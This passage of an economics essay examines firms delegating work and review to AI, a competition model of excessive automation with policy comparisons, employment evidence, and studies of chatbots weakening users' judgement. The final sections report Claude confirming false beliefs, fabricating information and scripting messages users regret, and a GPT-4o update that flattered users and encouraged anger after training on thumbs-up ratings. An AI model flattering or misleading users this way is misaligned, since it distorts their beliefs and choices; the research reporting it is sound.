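Companies can keep reviewers alert by planting known errors in the work and checking who catches them, as airports do by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If 5% of cases contained planted errors, the bonus in the simplified example would stay near $80 however accurate the AI became, and the company could pay it only on the planted cases. Professional pride and the fear of losing a licence also make people careful. But planting errors and paying bonuses costs money, and a company has a commercial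 reason to do it only if missed errors would cost it more.

### A company whose output outran its reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces such a change at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the engineers a goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before adding them to the product.

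The company gave He and colleagues records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers began using AI in different months. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers whose AI use stayed the same. The method assumes that without AI both groups would have followed the same trend.

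Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, and the rest of the increase came from wider changes in the company. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects.

Human review didn't keep up. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Throughout, people approved roughly half of pull requests without comment. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

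For an average developer, these shares mean that about 8 changes a month drew a human comment before and about 9 did afterwards. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 2 to about 14. People at the company were doing roughly as much detailed reviewing as before, but AI was producing and approving a growing amount of work without them.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were not unusually likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. The AI reviewers may have been good enough to replace some human review. Or the damage may take longer to appear, since the study couldn't measure outages, hidden defects or how hard the code will be to maintain. Either way, these measures showed no loss for managers to weigh against the time they saved, and a company in that position has little commercial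 reason to restore human review.

Code changes written by AI were about as likely as comparable ones to get a human review, and after the first review they took about 20% longer to win approval, so people hadn't simply stopped paying attention to them. The shortage of reviewers affected all the code. The company was a favourable setting for AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

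Cursory review also happens in open-source projects, where anyone may propose changes and many contributors are volunteers, so commercial competition can't explain all of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compares pull requests written by people, by AI and by both together. Project members closed most of the joint ones without explicit review. They also approved joint pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when the contributor had little responsibility for the code than when the contributor was a core member.

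### How widely firms use agents

The McKinsey survey is broader but less detailed. Between 4 May and 8 June 2026, 1,719 people answered questions about their organisations. The survey defined AI agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at about 22%.

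A company can count as scaling agents even if it does so in only one department, so the 40% doesn't measure how much of its work agents do. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* found that no business function came close to that figure. Across all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in information technology, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing. The respondents came from 97 countries, but they described their own employers, and some may have had reason to make them look advanced.

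Anthropic regularly publishes an index of how people use its AI system, Claude. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025, the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. By January 2026, however, Anthropic found that collaboration had grown again on its website, to just over half of conversations, with people refining work with Claude, asking for feedback or trying to learn something. Automation still dominated among developers and businesses that had built Claude into their own software, where a program often sends the request and nobody is there to discuss the answer.

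Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares Claude Code, a tool that works through longer tasks, with ordinary chat and an office tool called Cowork, taken together. A classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when they asked for the same kind of output. Producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of discussion in chat, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

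The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, so better AI doesn't fully explain it. Product design also seems to matter, although people may choose Claude Code because they already want to delegate. Anthropic also found signs that people stay involved in valuable work. Chats about tasks from better-paid occupations had about 1.5 times as many rounds as those from the worst-paid group. The index covers only Claude, and Anthropic can't tell from a single prompt how carefully somebody read the result.

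### Profit, expected profit and fashion

Firms may delegate decisions to AI because doing so has already raised their profits, because they expect it to, or because other firms are doing it. Profits so far can't explain most of this delegation. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents said AI had made any positive contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as a year earlier. Only 6% credited it with at least 5% of earnings and described its value as significant. But 60% expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year, so at least 23% expected more investment without reporting any gain in earnings.

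The gains from AI may have grown even though the share stayed at 37%, because firms already in that group could have earned more from AI than before. Many respondents also reported lower costs or higher revenue in particular departments. But if delegation reliably raised a company's profits, the share would probably have grown as more companies scaled up their use of AI.

In software, a large gain on one task can shrink before it reaches the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes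 to code). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can install). Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues think people became the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the changes and launch the product. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. A simple formula with that elasticity shows the effect:

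Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is finished software, X is code and H is human effort at the later stages. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises finished output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The weights of one half are invented, but other weights also produce a ceiling.

These results suggest that delegation does not yet bring large gains everywhere. They also show why firms want to automate review. In the formula, doubling both the code and the later stages doubles finished output, so a firm with plenty of AI-written code gains most by speeding up the stages people still do. The company that He and colleagues studied did this by moving much of its review to AI.

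The gap between code and releases may partly close with time. Quartz (2026) notes that developers may release code weeks or months after writing it, and that autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025. The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use. In the company studied by He and colleagues, AI nearly doubled output, but only after about nine months of use. From the 1970s to the 1990s, businesses likewise waited years for computers to pay off, until they had reorganised their work. A firm can therefore invest sensibly in AI before it sees a profit.

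Expectations of AI can also be too high. Last year 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% now report that it did. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit research organisation, developers using AI believed they had finished 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer, according to Quartz. METR later found some signs of a speedup with newer tools, but called the evidence unreliable. Managers who decide how much to delegate to AI by asking staff whether it helps may therefore be misled.

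Some firms seem to push AI on their staff because it is fashionable. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt its AI tools. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Five of them reported pushing out employees who refused to use AI, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether managers are following fashion or acting on a serious forecast, since a company that waits for proof may find that a rival has already learned to use the technology.

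This evidence best fits the explanation that firms hand decisions to AI mainly because they expect to profit, though some are imitating other firms and a minority have already gained. It is less clear that competition is responsible, because none of these studies compares similar firms under strong and weak competition. Large companies are expanding their use of AI agents more than small ones, but this could be because they have more money and technical staff.

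If firms delegate decisions to AI because they hope for profit, those that are disappointed may stop, as McDonald's did with its drive-through system. Stopping is harder once the people who knew how to do the work have left.

### Delegated tasks and delegated authority

Most of these figures count the tasks that firms delegate to AI. The insurance company that automated its claims delegated a task when it had AI draft letters, but it delegated authority when it let AI settle claims without anyone's approval. Human influence depends mainly on who has authority, so AI could write many more letters with almost no effect on human influence.

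Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude carries out a task from start to finish under human supervision, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. The figure therefore shows rapid growth in delegated tasks, with people still formally in charge.

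AI can gain authority over decisions that people still formally supervise. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes an argument by Ruschemeier and Hondrich that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple. A person may remain formally responsible for a decision while relying heavily on the machine's output. If employees have time to read only a fraction of their AI agents' work, the agents end up deciding many details, even though no manager chose to give them that power.

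But managers have never read everything their staff produce. A factory manager inspects a sample of bolts and investigates when too many fail. Anthropic's employees have begun to supervise agents similarly, by building tools to monitor them. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of their interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today. Managers who supervise this way keep their authority if the sample reveals serious problems and they can still stop the work.

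The most successful companies in the McKinsey survey, a group of only 92 respondents, were more likely than others to have decided when a person must check an AI system's output. They were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business functions. Some human oversight is evidently compatible with competitive success. But these rules also define when no check is needed, and the survey doesn't show how much work requires one.

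The clearest transfer of authority in this evidence is at the software company, where almost a third of changes eventually reached the approval stage without human review and some were approved automatically. AI had gained authority over individual pieces of code, but managers still directed the company. People chose which products to build, set the budget and could have switched the tools off.

Employees sometimes resist losing this kind of authority. One company in Anthropic's interviews tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process. The reviewers objected, and managers considered offering them gift cards to cooperate, according to Under30CEO. They could resist because the company still needed them to make the new process work.

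## Can competition push automation beyond what benefits even the firms?

Economists can use a model to isolate the effect of competition by adding rivals and holding everything else fixed. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built a model in which competing firms automate so much that they earn less than they would if they all automated less.

The argument starts from the fact that workers are also customers. Suppose five companies employ most of the people who buy from them. One company replaces a worker with AI and saves $10,000 a year. The worker finds only part-time work and spends $20,000 a year less, spread evenly over the five companies. The company that replaced her loses $4,000 in sales, so it gains $6,000 overall, while its four rivals together lose $16,000. If all five do the same, each saves $10,000 but loses $20,000 in sales. Yet no company would gain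 by rehiring its own worker, because it would give up $10,000 in savings to recover $4,000 in sales.

Automation in this model means replacing a worker, so it is narrower than delegation, which can leave everyone in their jobs.

### The model step by step

Every firm starts with the same number of tasks and one worker per task. All firms decide at the same time what share of their tasks to automate, and they know exactly how layoffs will affect sales. They charge the same price, so each receives an equal share of customer spending. The table defines the symbols and gives example values based on Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative figures.

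| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage per task | 1 |
| c | Cost of AI per task | 0.3 |
| s = w − c | Saving from automating a task | 0.7 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend in the sector | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that new jobs or transfers replace | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Spending the sector loses per automated task | 0.35 |
| k | Friction: how fast the cost of fitting in AI rises as firms reach harder tasks | 1 |
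| N | Number of firms | 5 |

A worker who loses a wage of 1 recovers 0.3 of it and is left 0.7 poorer. She would have spent half of that 0.7 in the sector, so the sector loses 0.35 in sales.

If a firm automates a share α of its tasks, and the average share across all firms is ᾱ, the firm's profit changes by

sα − ℓᾱ − ½kα²

measured as a share of its original wage bill. The first term is the saving on wages, the second is the firm's part of the lost sales, and the third is the cost of fitting AI into the work. The firm is only one of N, so automating one more task raises the average by only 1/N of a task. It therefore counts a loss of ℓ/N rather than ℓ, and it stops automating when s − ℓ/N − kα reaches zero. Each firm automates the share

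α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

Firms that decided together to maximise their total profit would count the whole loss ℓ and automate only (s − ℓ)/k. The gap between the two is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

These formulas hold as long as the shares fall between 0 and 100%. In the example, five competing firms automate 63% of tasks, although they would earn the most by automating 35%.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Rise in profit, as a share of the original wage bill | Workers' income compared with before AI |
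|---|---|---|---|
| One, or any number acting together | 35% | 0.061 | 76% |
| Two | 53% | 0.046 | 63% |
| Five | 63% | 0.022 | 56% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 0 | 51% |

Workers' income in the table includes the lost income that new jobs and transfers replace. More competition leaves both workers and owners with less money. A monopolist automates the jointly best share because it bears all the lost sales itself.

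Five firms still earn more than they did before AI, but they forgo almost two-thirds of the possible gain. With unlimited competitors, the gain falls to exactly zero, but only because the saving in this example is twice the lost demand. If AI cost 0.5 per task instead of 0.3, an unlimited number of firms would automate half their tasks, and their profits would be lower than before AI by 5% of the wage bill.

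Firms can't avoid the problem just by foreseeing it. If four firms automate 63% of their tasks and the fifth stops at 35%, the fifth loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs and saves less on wages than they do, so its profit falls to 0.017 below its level before AI. If the other four stop at 35% instead, the fifth gains 0.061 by also stopping there and 0.100 by automating 63%. In both cases, the fifth firm earns 0.039 more by automating 63% than by stopping at 35%. Game theorists call a choice that is best whatever the others do a dominant strategy.

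### Which policies close the gap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare several policies by asking whether each changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. The table applies their formulas to the five firms in the example.

| Policy | Tasks automated | Joint optimum | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% | 28 |
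| Replacing 60% of lost wages instead of 30% | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Giving workers all profits | 58% | 35% | 23 |
| Agreement among four of the five firms | 42% in the four, 63% in the fifth | 35% | 7 in the four, 28 in the fifth |
| Tax of 0.28 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, employed or not. It protects living standards, but it raises firms' sales by the same amount however many workers they lay off, so it doesn't change the best share to automate. It could widen the gap if higher sales attracted new firms, since the gap grows with the number of competitors. The best share stays the same only if the payments are unconditional. Wage insurance goes to people who have lost their jobs, so it replaces some of the spending that layoffs remove.

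A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. A firm that keeps 70% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible, and the same amount of automation achieves this.

Giving workers a share of profits somewhat reduces excessive automation. When automation lowers sales across the sector, it also lowers the profits that workers receive and spend, so each firm bears more of the damage it causes. But workers spend only half their income in the sector, so part of the money still leaves it. Firms also wouldn't share profits voluntarily, because a firm that gave its workers an extra dollar of profit would get back only 10 cents in sales. The workers would spend 50 cents in the sector, and 40 cents of that would go to the firm's rivals.

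Every firm has a reason to stay out of an agreement to limit automation. With four firms in the agreement, each member gains 4.4% of its wage bill and the outsider gains 8.1%. A member that left would gain 5.1%, even after the remaining three responded by automating more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily see how much their rivals automate, and that a threat to retaliate later does little good if automation is hard to reverse. They argue these last two points in words, outside their model, which has only one round of decisions. Real firms deal with one another for years, and some cartels do hold together.

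A Pigouvian tax charges a firm for the cost it imposes on others. Each automated task costs the four rivals a combined ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.28, in lost sales. A tax of 0.28 reduces the firm's saving per task from 0.7 to 0.42. Its own lost sales of 0.07 reduce that to 0.35, so it automates 35% of tasks, which is the joint optimum.

The tax makes firms better off only if the government returns the money to them. It raises 0.098 of each firm's original wage bill. A firm that got nothing back would earn 0.037 less than before AI, whereas under untaxed competition it would earn 0.022 more. Without a refund, firms would therefore have reason to oppose the tax, even though it corrects their excessive automation.

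Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend the tax revenue on displaced workers, either by replacing their income or by retraining them. Both uses shrink the problem, because workers with more income buy more. In the example, if displaced workers received all the revenue as income, the right tax would settle at 0.20 and firms would automate 45% of their tasks.

Collecting such a tax would be hard. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that authorities could use payroll records and purchases of AI services to estimate how much a firm has automated. But a new company that relies on AI from the start has no former employees to count, and if only one country taxes automation, firms may move it abroad.

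The paper's claim that only an automation tax closes the gap is also too strong. A subsidy of 0.28 for every task that stays with a worker would give firms in the model the same incentive. The subsidy would cost the government about 0.18 of the wage bill, whereas the tax would raise money, but the government would not have to measure automation.

### Where does the lost spending go?

The example assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of the sector that employs them, which is true of hardly any real industry. If insurance employees spent 2% of their income on insurance, each automated task would reduce the industry's sales by only 0.014, and the gap among five insurers would be about one percentage point. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a one-sector model understates the problem, since laid-off workers spend less on everything. That is a good reason to apply the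 model to the whole economy, but it would then also have to account for what happens to the money that firms save.

In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. In an extension where they spend half, the five firms automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%. If owners spend 90%, the firms automate 45%. The gap closes completely only if owners spend all their profits in the sector. That is implausible for a single industry, but across the whole economy even profits that owners save can pay for something, such as a data centre whose builders earn wages.

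Gerard MacDonell, an economic forecaster quoted by Finviz, raised this objection to a Citrini Research essay that described a similar spiral of layoffs and falling sales. He argued that production creates income, and that whoever receives that income will probably spend or invest it. But they may not, and total spending can still fall if owners try to save more than firms want to invest.

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model the whole economy to find out when this happens. In the model, workers spend all their wages, while owners save a larger share as they grow richer. Automation moves income from workers to owners, so consumption falls, and firms that expect weak sales also invest less. Without an economic policy response, output can fall even though productivity has risen. As in the Layoff Trap, each firm ignores the sales that other firms lose when it automates.

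But if the central bank sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same automation produces a boom. Firms invest to use the new technology, and workers later consume more because the growth in output outweighs their smaller share of it. Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles. At first, real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed, and because employers rarely cut pay, this requires prices to rise. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily set. Employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour would ease both problems. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump or call it the most likely outcome.

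Firms in the model always automate every task they can, so these policies keep people employed without slowing automation. If the problem with automation is lost spending, a government can restore that spending and let firms automate as they like.

Prices also complicate the claim that everyone loses. In the Layoff Trap's basic model, firms always sell the same quantity of goods, and the price falls when customers have less to spend. Anyone whose income hasn't fallen can then buy more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure workers' and owners' incomes in money, which leaves out this benefit. They acknowledge this for AI that produces more than the worker it replaces, but it is also true of their basic model.

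AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers gain more if AI is far better than the people it replaces, because it lowers prices and makes the work that still needs people a bottleneck. In the Layoff Trap, more productive AI pushes firms further past the level of automation that maximises their profits. Each firm automates more in the hope of producing more and taking customers from its rivals, but the rivals do the same and nobody's share grows. Both arguments can be true, because workers may be able to buy more than before even while firms automate too much for their own profits.

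### When is there no gap?

The gap depends on displaced workers losing income. If they recovered all of it, ℓ would be zero and competition would cause no excess automation. If they found jobs that paid 20% more, firms would automate too little, because each would share the extra customers with its rivals. In the example, five firms would then automate 72% of tasks, when 80% would be best for them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think most economies are far from either case, since studies of past layoffs found large and lasting earnings losses. They accept that workers retrain and new occupations appear over time, so the right tax should shrink.

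Falling wages would slow automation, because they reduce what a firm saves by replacing a worker. If the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.6, five firms would automate only 26% of tasks, still above the joint optimum of 9% at that wage. Workers who kept their jobs would earn 40% less.

The gap can also vanish because automation becomes too easy. If the friction k fell from 1 to 0.35, firms would automate every task whether they competed or acted together, and so would a monopolist. The firms' profits would rise by 17.5% of the original wage bill, while workers' income would fall to 30% of its original level. Competition makes firms automate more than is good for them only while some tasks are costly to automate. Once AI is cheap and easy to adopt, firms would automate everything for profit even without competition.

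### What the employment data show

The argument in The Layoff Trap depends on layoffs large enough to reduce spending across a sector or an economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to individual cases, such as the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary.

In broader figures, however, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement by AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* studied payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

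Young workers are an exception. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs or resignations. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers.

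Economists disagree about whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring. David Deming of Harvard told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that the decline started about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies were less willing to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do from home. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

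Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they accounted for remote work and rising interest rates, and when they left out technology firms. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They describe the pattern as an early indicator and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

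The size of the change matters as much as its cause for the Layoff Trap. Reduced hiring could set off the mechanism without layoffs, because young people who never get hired also have less to spend. But young people are a small part of the workforce, and the unemployment rate for recent graduates was only a little over 5%, according to Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026). Consumer spending in the United States has also held up, led by rich households, which suggests that people who gain from rising profits and share prices spend some of those gains.

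Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose watching for falling profits in industries that are laying off many workers. Cost-cutting technology normally raises profits, so a fall would suggest that firms had automated beyond what benefits them. They expect this pattern to appear first in industries with many small competitors, such as customer support, rather than among the dominant technology companies. They acknowledge that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale and that the effect may stay too small to detect if workers find new jobs quickly.

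### Other ways to automate too much

Several economists had already argued that firms can automate too much for reasons other than competition. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas build on, warned in 2020 about "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without making production much cheaper. A machine that does a $40,000 job for $39,000 saves its owner $1,000, but the worker may lose the whole salary, and society gains little to offset that loss. This problem comes from weak technology, so better AI would help, whereas in the Layoff Trap better AI increases the excess automation.

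In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) apply this idea to junior jobs, where people learn the skills they need for senior ones. If AI is just productive enough for firms to adopt it for junior tasks, people earn less early in their careers and more of their pay comes later. Fewer people then choose careers that require years of experience, so the economy eventually has too few experienced workers and produces less. If AI does the junior tasks much better than people, the gain outweighs this loss. The employment data for young workers make this mechanism worth watching, because the damage would come years after firms stopped hiring them.

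In 2025, Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi found another cause of excessive automation. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, their model concerns displaced workers who can't borrow while they move to new work. A worker with a mortgage and no savings may have to cut her spending drastically for a year, even if a good job awaits her, and the firm that replaced her has no reason to consider this hardship. A firm without rivals would make the same decision. In this model, a government would limit automation to protect workers, whereas in the Layoff Trap it would do so even if it cared only about profits.

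Asriyan and colleagues found that financial restrictions can either reduce or increase the output lost when firms automate junior work, because these restrictions affect interest rates as well as people's ability to borrow. Better access to credit therefore may not reduce the loss.

In the 2015 working paper *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues asked whether smart machines could leave people unable to buy what the machines produce. Kotlikoff explains in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* how this can happen. People in the model work and save when young and spend all their savings when old. Some write code, while others do work that machines can't. When a new technology makes code last longer, demand for programmers rises, wages go up and the economy booms. But the old code keeps running after its authors have retired or died, so young programmers have to compete with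 it. Their wages fall and they save less. The economy then has less machinery and equipment, and may end up producing less than if the code had never improved.

Owners in the Layoff Trap cause damage by spending too little of their profits on what their firms sell, while older owners in *Robots Are Us* cause it by spending too much and leaving too little capital to the next generation. Redistribution can prevent the decline in *Robots Are Us* by giving the young something to save, but a universal basic income in the Layoff Trap doesn't change any firm's decision to automate. A government that didn't know which problem it had could easily choose the wrong policy.

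Whether people keep finding new work affects the results of all these models. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect new tasks for people to offset at least some of those that machines take over. Kotlikoff objects that in their best-known model only people can invent new tasks, while AI already helps to develop new products. If AI can also do most of the new tasks, past recoveries from automation are a poor guide to what will happen next time.

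### Income and influence

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare the amount of automation firms choose with the amount that maximises profits. A policy can close that gap without keeping people at work. In the example, replacing 60% of lost wages instead of 30% narrowed the gap but raised automation from 63% of tasks to 66%. If displaced workers recovered their whole income, firms would automate 70% of tasks and the gap would disappear. A former claims handler who lives on wage insurance can still choose what to buy, but she can't go on strike or refuse to reject a claim she considers valid.

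The automation tax keeps more people employed but treats all tasks alike. An insurer would pay the same tax for an AI system that answers the telephone as for one that decides who gets compensation, if each replaced the same number of workers. The insurer could keep people answering the telephone and let AI make the decisions. A tax meant to preserve citizens' political influence would have to distinguish between these tasks. The tax in the model could restore all the wages and profits lost to excessive automation while people continued to lose their say over what firms do.

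## Do users reject AI that weakens their own judgement?

People who lose influence as workers still have some as customers, because they can refuse AI systems that harm them. But they have to notice the harm first. Unlike a leaking kettle, an AI system that someone consults about her marriage or health can affect the judgement she would use to decide whether its advice is good.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

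In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Anthropic calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. In its example, a user is going through a rough patch with her partner. Claude might agree without question that the partner is manipulative. It might tell her to put protecting herself ahead of talking, when she would have put talking first. Or it might draft an angry message that she sends unchanged and later regrets.

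The researchers couldn't see what users valued or what they did after closing the chat, so they mostly measured a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation counted as severe for beliefs if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, and as severe for actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

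| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Conversations that could severely distort a user's beliefs are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. The risk also depends on the subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

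Claude rarely pushed users into giving up their own judgement. Most of them asked it for verdicts and scripts, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?", and accepted the answers. False beliefs came mainly from sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to flatter or agree with its user, and much less often from Claude making things up.

Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of all conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had written. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message may not tell Claude.

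### What the ratings reward

Users can give a conversation with Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions all received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so generous ratings for chats about relationships don't fully explain it.

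In conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Part of this difference arises because the researchers identified harmful actions partly by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and false beliefs partly by expressions of gratitude, such as "you've opened my eyes". Still, users who are grateful for a false belief have no reason to complain about it.

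Ratings given at the time also miss later regret. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI system to write a message to a former partner, and 200 of them come to wish they hadn't sent it. If only 10 return to the chat to say so, the other 190 still appear satisfied to the developer. But the ratings don't prove that people would choose the distorting answer over a more careful one, because nobody showed the same users a different answer.

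The ratings matter because developers often train AI systems with a preference model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement. Picking the answers that the model scored highest didn't much change how often Claude did this. The model therefore didn't simply reproduce the preference that users showed in their ratings, but it didn't counteract that preference either.

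Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users would have left ratings about them, and personal conversations would have become a larger part of the sample.

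### From one conversation to an economy

Sharma and colleagues argue that competition links these conversations to gradual disempowerment. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with AI systems working alone. Suppose editors at a publishing house use an AI system to pick out the manuscripts worth reading, and they publish twice as many successful books as rivals whose editors read everything. The rivals then copy them. If the editors' choices no longer reflect what they value in a book, competition has spread that distortion through the trade, even though people still hold all the editing jobs.

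Distortions can also compound for a single user. Someone who ends a friendship on an AI's bad advice has one fewer person to question the next piece of advice.

The evidence for this link is weak so far. The risky conversations are mostly about private life. Software development, where companies have strong commercial reasons to use AI, accounts for about 40% of Claude conversations, but very few of those are risky. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on this link. The claims handlers in the insurance example lost their say over who gets paid without any damage to their judgement.

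### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the new version praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also encouraged users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

User feedback had favoured this version twice. In training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Just before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users'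 response.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when users' reactions looked good.

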